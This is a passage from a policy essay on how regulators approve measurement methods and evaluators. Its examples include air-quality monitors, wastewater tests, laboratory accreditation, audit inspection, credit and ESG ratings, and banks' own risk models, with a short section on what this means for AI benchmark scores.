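Georgia's analysis suggests that the fixed subtraction is a weakness, because the gap between the T640 and the filter grows as the air gets dirtier. When Georgia instead multiplied every reading by 0.813233, whatever the temperature, only a few of the 217 sites still had a bias above 10%. This is good evidence against Teledyne's formula, although a single factor wouldn't necessarily correct readings affected by smoke. Hanley (2023), writing for EPA when the update came out, had warned that readings at sites with heavy woodsmoke might still be unacceptably high.

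Applying the formula to old data also produced some errors. Georgia recalculated the corrected values and found errors of up to 1 µg/m³, caused partly by rounding mistakes. In Shelby County, Tennessee, the local agency reported that a significant bias began only after it installed the update. The agency eventually replaced the instrument.

An experiment in Macon, Georgia, suggests that the T640's humidity setting causes part of the problem. The monitor controls the humidity of the air it samples, and the manual requires a setting of 35%. Between January and July 2025, a monitor at this setting read 14.6% higher than the filter, while another set to 5% read 15.0% lower. The state then tried 20%, with better preliminary results, and began testing settings of 10% or 20% elsewhere. An agency that adopted a better setting on its own would depart from the manual and could lose the designation that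 makes its readings legally usable.

The dispute has continued into 2026. The NR3 Coalition represents manufacturers, mining companies and other industries that would have to pay for pollution controls. On 6 January it filed a request for correction, a procedure for asking a federal agency to fix information it has published. Among other things, it asked EPA to stop using T640 data in costly regulatory decisions, commission an independent review of the correction and test future monitors in heavy smoke before approving them. The coalition has an interest in lower readings, but much of its evidence comes from state agencies.

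Those agencies have added their own letters. AAPCA, an association of state and local air agencies, reported in *RFC 26002* (2026), dated 12 March, that its members were rejecting T640 data and moving to other instruments. Georgia, which has gone back to filter samplers for legal purposes at almost all of its T640 sites, wrote in April to support the coalition's recommendations. EPA's web page for the request, *RFC 26002* (2026), listed no reply as of its 16 March update.

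### Areas close to the limit

An area that exceeds the PM2.5 limit faces stricter permits for factories, and its state has to plan how to clean the air. By the formula from the bottled-water example, a monitor that reads 20% high wrongly puts an area over the limit if the area's filter average is above 7.5 and no higher than 9.0 µg/m³. With the 9.6% bias that remained in Georgia after the correction, the affected range is about 8.2 to 9.0. The correction could therefore determine whether an area is found to exceed the limit. A map in Gantt's *PM Data Analysis* (2024), a set of EPA slides, shows that the correction lowered the averages used for legal decisions by between almost nothing and more than 1 µg/m³.

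Klamath Falls, Oregon, was already violating a PM2.5 limit when the state installed T640X monitors in 2018 and 2019. State officials estimated that the monitors read 20% to 70% higher than neighbouring instruments. North-western air agencies, in comments quoted by the coalition, said that the state had to accept the inflated results and that the town's efforts to cut pollution "were seemingly invalidated".

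EPA has yet to decide which areas violate the new limit. A federal appeals court left the limit in place in 2026 (Lawrence, 2026, *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*). In July another court ordered EPA to finish classifying areas by 6 February 2027 (Jones, 2026, *EPA PM2.5 Ruling Sets 2027 Compliance Path*). The quality of the T640 data may therefore soon affect many decisions at once.

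### Why the entry test was not enough

AAPCA says EPA designation is generally the only assurance agencies have that an instrument will match the reference method. Yet designation requires as few as 115 days of comparison at four sites, and the T640 later ran year-round at hundreds of sites. The required test sites cover cold, dust, humidity and several kinds of chemical particle, but none needs to have wildfire or woodstove smoke.

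Differences in how filters were handled may also have contributed. EPA's auditors found a smaller gap than the states did, which suggests that the states' routine filters gave somewhat lower readings than the auditors' filters. A manufacturer running an admission test has good reason to handle its filters as carefully as an auditor would. A monitor could therefore match the filters in the test but not those in everyday use, even if it performed identically in both.

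A longer entry test would have helped, but it could never cover every site and season. States kept filter samplers beside some of the T640s, which exposed the problem and produced the data for correcting it. But the system had no rule requiring prompt action on this evidence. Once the network showed a persistent bias, EPA could have required a correction or limited new purchases, both less drastic than cancelling a designation. Instead, almost seven years passed between designation and correction, while the number of monitors grew more than tenfold.

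### When the method defines the quantity

Auditors' filters and states' filters disagree, so a monitor can't match both. Georgia argues that monitors should match the states' filters, even if those read low. Most of the health studies behind the PM2.5 limit used such filters, so if they read 10% low, EPA also set the limit 10% lower than it otherwise would have. Comparing more accurate readings with that limit would make it stricter than the health evidence implied. On this argument, the best method is the one that reproduces the measurements used to set the limit, including their errors.

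PM2.5 is partly independent of the method, since the particles exist whether or not anyone filters them. A method-defined quantity, by contrast, has no meaning apart from the procedure used to measure it. Wastewater regulators limit several such quantities, and "oil and grease" is the best known.

The term "oil and grease" covers many substances. In the standard procedure, a laboratory acidifies the water, shakes it with a solvent that takes up the greasy material, then evaporates the solvent and weighs what remains. The residue may contain cooking fat, engine oil and wax, but chlorophyll and some dyes also count if they dissolve in the solvent. Petrol largely escapes because it evaporates with the solvent. Any two good methods should find the same amount of cadmium, because it is an element, but a laboratory that uses a different solvent for oil and grease may get a different amount without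 making a mistake.

For many years the solvent was Freon-113, one of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. As countries phased these chemicals out in the 1990s, EPA had to find a replacement. It tested several solvents on industrial wastes, and none matched Freon-113's results on every waste. It chose hexane and in 1999 approved the new procedure as Method 1664. The method's title uses the name "n-hexane extractable material", which is more accurate than "oil and grease".

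In an invented example, a litre of waste water contains 12 milligrams of oil, which both solvents dissolve completely, and 4 milligrams of a waxy material, which Freon-113 dissolves completely and hexane only by half. The old method, using Freon-113, gives 16 milligrams, and the new one, using hexane, gives 14. If the factory's permit allows 15, the change of solvent turns a violation into a pass, although the factory has changed nothing and neither laboratory has made a mistake. EPA therefore had to consider how the new method would affect existing permit limits, as well as whether it worked.

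This is why Part 136, which governs test methods for waste water, forbids laboratories to modify a method that defines the quantity it measures. Its examples of such quantities include oil and grease, suspended solids, and biochemical oxygen demand, which is the amount of oxygen that microbes use while breaking down waste. Laboratories can generally modify other approved methods if they show that the modified method performs as well as the original.

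Laboratories usually prove that a modified method works by adding a known amount of a substance to clean water and checking that the method recovers it. For oil and grease, the usual test substances are hexadecane, an oily hydrocarbon, and stearic acid, a fatty acid. A new solvent could recover both completely and still dissolve a different share of the mixture in a factory's waste than the old one did. The test would show that the laboratory worked carefully, but not that it was still measuring the same quantity.

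The restriction still allows some changes. Under Method 1664, laboratories may change some of the extraction equipment but may not replace the weighing step with an infrared reading. EPA has to decide which steps define the quantity and which are only ways of carrying out the measurement.

### Are AI capability scores method-defined?

A benchmark score, like a measurement of oil and grease, depends on the method used. Changing the tasks, instructions, tools, number of attempts or marking can change the score, and there is no equivalent of the weighed filter to show which version is right. A score of 62% for "coding ability" means little without the tasks and settings. If this view is correct, a regulator who bases a pass mark on a benchmark score should protect the settings as EPA protects hexane, and a new benchmark would need its own pass mark because it would measure a new quantity.

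Contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a system's training data, is a good reason to doubt this view. A system that has memorised the answers gets a high score. If the score were purely method-defined, it would be correct, just as chlorophyll correctly counts as oil and grease. Evaluators call it misleading because they want to know how the system handles tasks it hasn't seen before. A regulator worried about cyberattacks likewise wants to know whether a system can break into computers. Two benchmarks can both be designed to measure that ability, and one can be less accurate.

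The ability to break into computers also needs a definition, because it depends on the defences, the time allowed and how much help the system gets from human experts. Two tests may therefore disagree because they measure different things. But the regulator can write the conditions it is worried about into the standard and then ask which methods measure the result most accurately. Nobody could do the same for oil and grease, because the solvent determines what counts as oil and grease, so a different solvent would not measure it more accurately.

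It therefore makes sense to treat the score on a named benchmark as method-defined, and the capability that a safety rule is meant to limit as something the benchmark only estimates. A pass mark written as a score is easy to apply consistently, but a developer can meet it by training for the test. Writing the pass mark as a capability could allow several methods, provided that evaluators had a reference to compare them with. Expensive trials under realistic conditions might serve as that reference for a few systems, as filter samplers do at some monitoring sites. Evaluators would have to keep repeating the trials, because a new AI system may differ from those in the original comparison as much as wildfire smoke differs from city air.

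## Should a regime approve the method, the evaluator or both?

EPA approved the T640 as an instrument, and any air agency that followed the manual could use its readings. A regime can instead approve the evaluators and leave the choice of method largely to them. Laboratory accreditation, financial auditing and credit rating work this way, but they differ in how closely anyone checks the methods and the results.

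### Accrediting laboratories

Accreditation has two layers, each with its own standard from ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories and covers staff competence, equipment, choice of methods, records and complaints. ISO/IEC 17011 applies to the accreditation bodies that decide whether a laboratory meets 17025. An accreditation body may not sell testing or consultancy of the kind it accredits, and the people who assess a laboratory may not make the final decision on it. The body must assess part of each laboratory's work at least every two years and a representative range of that work within each accreditation cycle, which can last at most five years.

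The requirements in 17025 depend on where the method came from. A laboratory that measures lead in tap water by a standard method has to verify the method, which means showing that its own staff and equipment can achieve the required performance. If the organisation that issued the method revises it, the laboratory repeats as much of the verification as necessary. Validation takes more work, and the laboratory has to do it if it modifies a standard method, uses a water method on apple juice, or develops its own method. Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, adds in *A011* that it accredits a laboratory's own method only once the validation is complete.

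The boundary between the two duties isn't always clear. European Accreditation's *40.5 Question on Validation / Verification of methods* records an enquirer's point that it depends on what counts as a "standard method". If a procedure in an instrument maker's manual counted, a laboratory would only have to verify it, even if nobody independent had validated it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Method validation* lists several ways for a laboratory to validate a method, including measuring reference materials, comparing results with those of another validated method or of other laboratories, studying the factors that influence the result, and assessing its uncertainty. One of these can be enough, so a laboratory doesn't have to compare its results with those of other laboratories, whereas the OECD normally requires such a comparison. The MCF-7 test for chemicals that mimic oestrogen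 gave perfect results at CertiChem and weaker ones elsewhere. CertiChem could probably have validated the test under 17025, and that would have been reasonable, because the accreditation would have covered only CertiChem's own results.

### Fixed and flexible scopes

A laboratory's accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope. Under a fixed scope, each entry names what the laboratory tests for, the material it tests and the method it uses. To add a method, the laboratory applies to the accreditation body and waits for an assessment.

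Under a flexible scope, the accreditation body approves a range of work, and the laboratory can add methods within that range without seeking approval for each one. For example, a laboratory might have a flexible scope for measuring pesticide residues in fruit and vegetables by mass spectrometry. When farmers start using a new pesticide, the laboratory can extend its method, validate the extension and issue accredited results straight away. It can't start testing meat or switch to an antibody-based kit. European accreditation bodies generally don't let laboratories introduce a new measurement principle under a flexible scope. OLAS's *A012* defines a measurement principle as the physical, chemical or biological phenomenon on which a test is based.

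ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation* describes how American laboratories obtain a flexible scope. The laboratory names the key staff, describes the flexibility it wants and explains how it will control the work. The accreditation body analyses the risk before agreeing. UKAS, the British accreditation body, lets a laboratory combine fixed and flexible parts in one scope.

The drawback of this freedom is that outside assessors check a new method only after its first use. Results from a faulty method could circulate for up to two years before an assessor visited, and assessors look at only a sample of the methods.

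### Recognition across borders

Accreditation bodies also recognise each other's decisions, so a laboratory accredited in one country doesn't need a second accreditation to serve customers in another. Until recently, two organisations ran the arrangements, ILAC mainly for laboratories and IAF mainly for certification bodies. According to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC, they decided in October 2019 to merge, and their successor admitted its first 156 accreditation bodies in 2025. The successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), began full operations on 1 January 2026 with a single Multilateral Recognition Arrangement. Accreditation bodies that want to join the arrangement undergo peer evaluation.

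UKAS sums up mutual recognition of accreditation as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". This recognition means that both laboratories are competent, but they may have used different methods, and a regulator can still insist on a particular one. The OECD has a similar slogan, but when two countries exchange data under its system, both laboratories have followed the same Test Guideline.

### Proficiency testing

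ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where they can. The usual way is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and scores what each one reports:

z = (x − X)/σ

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the value the organiser has assigned to the material, and σ is the standard deviation, or spread of results, that the organiser considers normal for competent work. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. A score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and at 3 or more the laboratory has to find the cause and correct it. If results follow the usual bell-shaped distribution with spread σ, a competent laboratory will reach 3 by chance about once in 370 tests.

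In an invented example, the organiser sends out water containing 20 micrograms of lead per litre and sets σ at 1.5:

| Laboratory | Result | Calculation | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.2 | (21.2 − 20)/1.5 | 0.8 | satisfactory |
| B | 16.4 | (16.4 − 20)/1.5 | −2.4 | warning |
| C | 25.1 | (25.1 − 20)/1.5 | 3.4 | action needed |

Laboratory C may have trained staff, a validated method and records that look perfect. But if, for example, a technician diluted the calibration solution incorrectly and wrote down the intended concentration, an assessor reading the files would find nothing wrong. The test sample would reveal the mistake because the organiser knows how much lead is in the water.

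The score depends heavily on σ. If the organiser had set it at 3, laboratory C would have scored 1.7 and passed. Staff also usually know which sample is the test and may take extra care with it.

A more serious limitation is that every laboratory can pass even when two methods disagree. In the bottled-water example, brand H measures 50 by the older method and 53 by the newer one. If half the laboratories use each method and the organiser takes the overall average as the correct value, *X* is 51.5. With σ at 2.5, the two groups score −0.6 and 0.6. These are excellent scores, yet half the laboratories would pass the brand and half would fail it. An organiser would see the gap by comparing the average results for each method, but not by looking at the individual scores.

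### Inspecting finished audits

Financial auditing gives evaluators more freedom and has no test samples. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatements, which are errors big enough to matter to an investor. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) registers the firms that audit public companies, sets the standards for their work and inspects them. Congress created the PCAOB after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

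The board's standards set out what an audit must achieve and require some specific procedures. Each firm develops its own methodology, including software, checklists and sampling rules, and can use it without the board's approval. PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024) tells firms to tailor their quality systems to their size and clients, and notes that firms in the same network may share methodologies.

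This freedom can affect whether an auditor accepts a company's accounts. The standards require the auditor to set a materiality threshold in dollars but don't give a percentage. Suppose a company earns $200 million before tax and has overstated its profit by $11 million. A firm that sets the threshold at 4% of profit, or $8 million, will insist on a correction. One that sets it at 7%, or $14 million, may accept the accounts if nothing else about the error is troubling. Investors would see the same standard wording in either firm's opinion.

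Inspectors make yearly visits to firms that audit more than 100 public companies and visit the rest at least once every three years. They choose most audits for their apparent risk and a few at random, and they examine only parts of each. The most serious findings, in Part I.A of the inspection report, are that the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. According to Cooley's *PCAOB Issues Advice to Audit Committees about the PCAOB Inspection Process*, a law firm's 2012 summary, the board doesn't issue these findings merely because it disagrees with a reasonable judgment. An inspector can therefore fault an unsupported threshold, but two firms with different, well-argued thresholds can both pass.

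Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

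Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB put the deficiency rate at 46% in 2023 and expected 39% for 2024. Because inspectors pick risky audits, these figures overstate how often ordinary audits are deficient. In a deficient audit, the auditor had too little evidence to vouch for the accounts, which may still be correct. The Center for Audit Quality says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not meant as a comprehensive assessment of a firm. The Center represents the audit industry, but the PCAOB also says in its *Inspection Procedures* that a report is not intended as an overall rating.

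### Who checks the inspector?

The four biggest firms' combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% by 2022, and later fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests instead that the regulator has become more lenient. The post calculates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance alone produced the combined fall, and a rate of 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued. It also notes that the board dated the four reports between 21 May and 22 July 2026, although it had dated all four on the same day the year before. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

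Politics makes the suspicion harder to dismiss. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of its members. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's budget was cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Meanwhile, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, audit regulators worldwide found problems in a slightly larger share of listed companies' audits in 2025 than in 2024. None of this proves that American inspectors went easy on the firms, but a deficiency rate depends on the evaluation method as well as the audits, so outsiders can't tell which changed.

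The PCAOB now plans to shift its inspections from individual audits to the firm's own quality system. In June 2026 its chairman, Logothetis, argued in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference* that inspectors draw conclusions about a whole firm from a small, non-statistical sample of its audits while testing its system very little. QC 1000, the new standard for these systems, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In September the PCAOB (2026) relaxed the standard, partly by dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outsider review how they judge their own systems. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The PCAOB hopes to start piloting the new inspections in 2027 and to use them fully in 2028, according to its *Supplemental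 Request for Comment*.

This would bring auditing closer to laboratory accreditation, where assessors examine the organisation as well as its work. A badly run firm can produce many bad audits, so the idea is sensible, but only if inspectors still read enough files to find out whether the system works. PCAOB staff outlined an approach in slides for discussion, but the board has not adopted it. Inspectors would review 10 to 25 of a lower-risk large firm's audits in the traditional way, plus some chosen for particular risks. In 2025 they inspected 64 at each of the four biggest firms. If 8% of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 20 would miss all of them about 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a sample of 64. The staff's approach would also replace Part I.A with a new scale of severity, making it harder to compare later results with the rates above.

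Inspection is also slow. For a company whose financial year ended in December 2024, inspectors reviewed the audit in 2025 and the public report came out in August 2026, more than 19 months after the year ended. By then, a flawed methodology could have shaped another year's audits.

### Registering credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade borrowers and bonds by how likely repayment is. American regulators began using these grades in their rules in the 1970s, for example to decide how much capital a brokerage firm had to hold. For decades SEC staff decided informally which agencies' grades counted. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced this with registration. An applicant must disclose its methods, past performance and conflicts of interest, and most applicants also need statements from at least ten large investors who have used their ratings.

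The same law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Its supporters wanted more competition and feared that official control would make ratings less independent. A rating is a forecast, and nobody knows the best way to make one. If the government chose a flawed method, every agency would make the same mistake, and investors might treat the ratings as government guarantees. Officials who controlled the method could also influence what companies and cities pay to borrow.

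The 2008 financial crisis exposed the weakness of leaving methods entirely to the agencies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 later lost it. The agencies' models had badly underestimated how many homeowners would default together if house prices fell across the country. The banks that created the securities also paid for the ratings and could take their business to a more generous agency.

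Critics concluded that disclosure was not enough, because few investors could check a complicated model and regulators had no power to reject it. But the crisis was an imperfect test of the 2006 law, because the SEC registered the first agencies under it only in 2007, after they had rated many of the worst securities.

When Congress tightened the law on credit rating agencies in 2010, it still barred the SEC from dictating their methods. It ordered the SEC to examine every registered agency each year and to require controls over how agencies adopt and change their methods. An agency's board must approve its methods, and the agency must tell users about significant changes and errors. Congress also told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, which reduced the harm a bad method could do without requiring anyone to judge the method.

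The SEC can still punish an agency for departing from its published method. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle SEC charges over its ratings of securities backed by commercial mortgages. The SEC had found that in 2011 S&P used a different calculation from the one it had described to investors. If S&P had announced the looser calculation, the SEC would have had a much weaker case.

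### Is a competent evaluator enough?

The best argument for approving evaluators instead of methods is speed. A laboratory with a flexible scope can validate a new procedure and start using it immediately, whereas EPA took more than a year to approve the chlorine sensor after it had been validated. Evaluators also know their own equipment and clients better than a regulator does, and they can change a flawed method without waiting for a new rule.

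But competence doesn't make results comparable. S&P's grades for borrowers chiefly reflect the likelihood of default, while Moody's grades for long-term debt also take account of how much lenders would lose. Consider two invented bonds:

| Bond | Chance of default | Share lost in a default | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 20% | 0.4% |
| Q | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |

An agency that ranks bonds by the chance of default will prefer Q, and one that ranks them by expected loss will prefer P. Both can have excellent data and make no mistakes. Further training or stricter inspection wouldn't make them agree, because they are measuring different things. Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct disagree partly for the same reason. A rule that required "a high rating from a registered agency" would set a different standard depending on which agency issued the rating.

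The disagreement can be useful to an investor who reads both ratings. It becomes a problem when a regulator attaches legal consequences to a single result and lets the evaluated company choose who produces it. The regulator then has to define the quantity precisely, even if it leaves the method open. If the method defines the quantity, as with oil and grease, the regulator has to fix the method as well.

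American drinking-water regulation approves both the method and the laboratory. That gives EPA control over differences between methods and over careless work, but it requires two sets of approvals. A less demanding compromise would be to let accredited evaluators choose their methods if they report which one they used and regularly test shared samples, with the results broken down by method. Laboratories can do this easily because an organiser can divide one batch of water into hundreds of bottles. It would be harder in auditing, where two firms rarely audit the same company in the same year. Anyone who wants to accredit AI evaluators would have to create the shared test cases first. Rating agencies often grade the same bonds, so their disagreements are visible immediately, but it can take years of defaults to show which agency was more accurate.

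## What happens when accepted methods multiply?

A company that can choose its evaluator often chooses its method at the same time. In the bottled-water example, this choice was useful because one method consistently gave higher results than the other. But a company can benefit from the choice even if none of the methods is biased, as long as their results contain some random error.

### The best of several honest results

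Suppose a factory emits 52 units of some pollutant and the limit is 50, so it ought to fail. The regulator accepts several methods. Each is right on average, but its results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 units, and the methods' errors are unrelated to each other. The factory tries all of them and submits the lowest result:

| Methods to choose from | Average lowest result | Chance of passing |
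|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0 | 31% |
| 2 | 49.7 | 52% |
| 3 | 48.6 | 67% |
| 5 | 47.3 | 84% |
| 10 | 45.8 | 98% |

With five methods available, a factory that should fail will usually pass. A regulator who validated each method separately would find nothing wrong, because the bias comes entirely from choosing among the results. The factory doesn't have to be dishonest. If it tries another method after each failure and stops at the first pass, its chance of passing is the same, and its managers may sincerely believe the earlier tests were faulty.

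The gain depends on how noisy the methods are. If the standard deviation were 1 unit instead of 4, the lowest of five results would average 50.8 and the factory would pass only 11% of the time. Method shopping therefore produces the largest gains where measurement is poor, which is especially the case where nobody has agreed on what to measure.

### Six ratings of the same company

ESG ratings score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, such as emissions, treatment of workers and board independence. Investors use them to choose shares, and some companies tie executives' pay to them. Rating firms have no common definition of good performance, and each developed its own method.

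*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six prominent ESG raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.54, one rater's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation of 0.99. The two agencies define their grades differently, but both are concerned with whether lenders will be repaid.

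To find out why the ESG raters disagreed, Berg and his co-authors obtained all 709 indicators behind the six ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water use or corruption. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category and then estimated how much weight the rater gave to each category. These reconstructed ratings accounted for between 79% and 99% of the variation in the originals, which was close enough to split the disagreement into three parts:

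| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | one rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | one rater considers lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | both consider lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

The shares of disagreement due to scope and measurement vary a lot between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, while measurement accounted for 79% of that between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv. The shares also depend on how broadly the categories are drawn. If staff turnover and court cases counted as different subjects, disagreement between a rater that uses one and a rater that uses the other would count as scope instead of measurement. The researchers repeated the analysis with categories from an accounting standards body and got consistent results,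 so their own sorting probably didn't produce the pattern.

Some of the measurement disagreement comes from raters letting their general impression of a company influence its score in each category. A company that scored well in one category tended to score well with the same rater in others, even after the researchers allowed for the company and the category. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores.

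Companies have some scope to shop for ESG ratings. Berg and colleagues say they can't do so as they can for credit ratings, because investors pay for ESG ratings, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) also recognises a business model in which companies buy their own. Even a company that pays for none of its ratings can advertise the best one. If scores followed a bell-shaped distribution and every pair of raters had a correlation of 0.54, the best of a company's six scores would on average be 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than about 80% of companies' scores.

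The EU regulation applies from 2 July 2026, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. Raters must get authorisation from the EU's securities regulator, though small firms temporarily face lighter rules. Their methods must be "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification", and most raters must review them at least once a year. Raters must also publish their methods and main assumptions, but not their trade secrets, and say whether a rating concerns financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. They may not sell consulting to companies or investors.

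Raters remain free to choose their methods because the regulation forbids authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods. Its preamble presents diversity as a way to serve different users and encourage competition. The American approach to credit rating agencies is similar. Britain will require ESG raters to be authorised from 29 June 2028, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

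These rules should help investors see why two ratings differ, but they probably won't bring the ratings much closer together. The EU prefers separate environmental, social and governance ratings, and a rater that combines them must disclose the weight of each. Yet weights caused only 6% of the disagreement in the 2014 data, and separate ratings agreed less than combined ones. The average correlation was 0.53 for environmental scores, 0.42 for social scores and 0.30 for governance.

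### Banks that model their own risk

Banks have a more direct interest in the outcome, because under some international rules they measure their own risk. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets minimum standards that its members then write into national law. A bank must have enough capital, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits, to absorb losses on its loans. Supervisors judge this by the capital ratio:

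capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Riskier loans get higher weights. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a capital ratio of 10%. If it can justify lower weights that reduce its risk-weighted assets to €80 billion, the ratio rises to 12.5% without any new capital.

Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the weights. The Basel II rules of 2004 also let a bank estimate risks with its own models if its supervisor approved them. For each borrower, the bank estimates the probability of default, and under the more advanced version it also estimates the share of the loan it would lose in a default. The regulator's formula turns these estimates into a weight. The weight is proportional to the share lost, so a bank that estimates a 50% loss in a default must hold twice as much capital against the loan as one that estimates 25%.

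In June 2012, the average weights of 67 large banks ranged from 11% to 62%, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013). Some variation was appropriate, because a bank that lends to safe governments should have lower weights than one that lends to small companies. The Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to differences in what the banks owned.

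To isolate the rest, the Committee asked 32 international banks from 13 jurisdictions for their risk estimates on a common list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each participating bank reported only on the borrowers it had lent to. This was similar to a ring trial, except that the banks making the estimates were also the parties being evaluated.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. They also estimated the share lost in a default, and for many governments the middle half of those estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Governments and large banks rarely default, so there was little data to resolve the differences. Some banks used expert judgment instead, and some applied figures from medium-sized companies to very large ones. Some also assigned lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region.

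The Committee then calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change if it used the median weights. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, of which €40 billion come from loans to governments, banks and large companies. If its weights for these loans are 20% below the median, using the median weights would raise the €40 billion to €50 billion (40 ÷ 0.8). Its total risk-weighted assets would rise to €110 billion, and its capital ratio would fall from 10% to 9.1%.

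Starting from a ratio of 10%, the real banks' results ranged from a fall of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.8, and 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one point. The gap between the extremes is large enough that two banks with identical loans and capital could have reported clearly different ratios. Only two banks would have lost more than one point, while eight would have gained more than one because their own estimates were more cautious than the median. This pattern doesn't fit the simple explanation that banks chose the most flattering model.

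The median may also have been wrong. The Basel Committee acknowledged that nobody knew the true level of risk, so an unusual bank might have been right. If all the banks had been too optimistic, the exercise would not have shown it. The calculation covered only about 40% of the banks' risk-weighted lending, so the effect on the full ratio could have been larger.

In 2017 the Basel Committee reduced banks' freedom to use their own risk models. Its *Basel III* (2017) gives excessive variation in risk-weighted assets as a main reason, and says that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the financial crisis. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, announced two changes that address the problem differently (BIS, 2017). One replaced banks' own models for operational risk, which covers losses from causes such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures,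 with a single standardised approach for all banks.

For credit risk, banks kept their models but got an "output floor". A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not be lower than 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. As the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* puts it, this limits the capital saving from models to 27.5%. Consider three invented banks whose assets would all come to €100 billion under the standardised approaches:

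| Bank | Own models | After the floor |
|---|---|---|
| A | €95 billion | €95 billion |
| B | €80 billion | €80 billion |
| C | €55 billion | €72.5 billion |

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a generous model, and supervisors don't have to prove the model wrong for the limit to apply. They have other tools, including tests that a trading desk's model must pass to stay in use. But the floor doesn't change the difference between banks A and B, and the standardised approach it relies on is crude. That approach can give two borrowers the same weight even when one is much safer. Once bank C has hit the floor, it gains nothing from measuring risk more accurately, and it can lend to the riskier borrower at a higher interest rate without needing more capital.

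Adoption has been uneven. By the end of September 2025, around 80% of member jurisdictions had put the floor and the new rules for credit and operational risk into effect, according to the Basel Committee. Only about a third had put every revised standard into force, according to *Risk.net*'s *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. In March 2026, the Committee's oversight body said about 75% of jurisdictions had implemented the outstanding standards or would do so shortly, according to MLex's *Central bank governors, supervisors cite progress on full Basel III implementation* (2026).

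Britain will start applying the Basel III framework on 1 January 2027 and phase in its output floor by 2030, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The EU already applies the framework but has extended the floor's introduction to 2032, according to Mondaq. American regulators issued new proposals on 19 March 2026, which Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* compares with the European rules. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the regulators rejected the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult choices about its own. *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) reports that the proposals also lack a starting date.

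By November the EU was considering options for rewriting its output floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) found that making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033. The reform was meant to make banks comparable, but it may therefore make capital ratios depend more on where a bank has its headquarters.

### Outsiders' methods for carbon credits

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, is the closest precedent for admitting third-party methods to a shared standard on a large scale. Banks build models for their own use, but under the CDM an outsider could propose a method that everyone else could then use.

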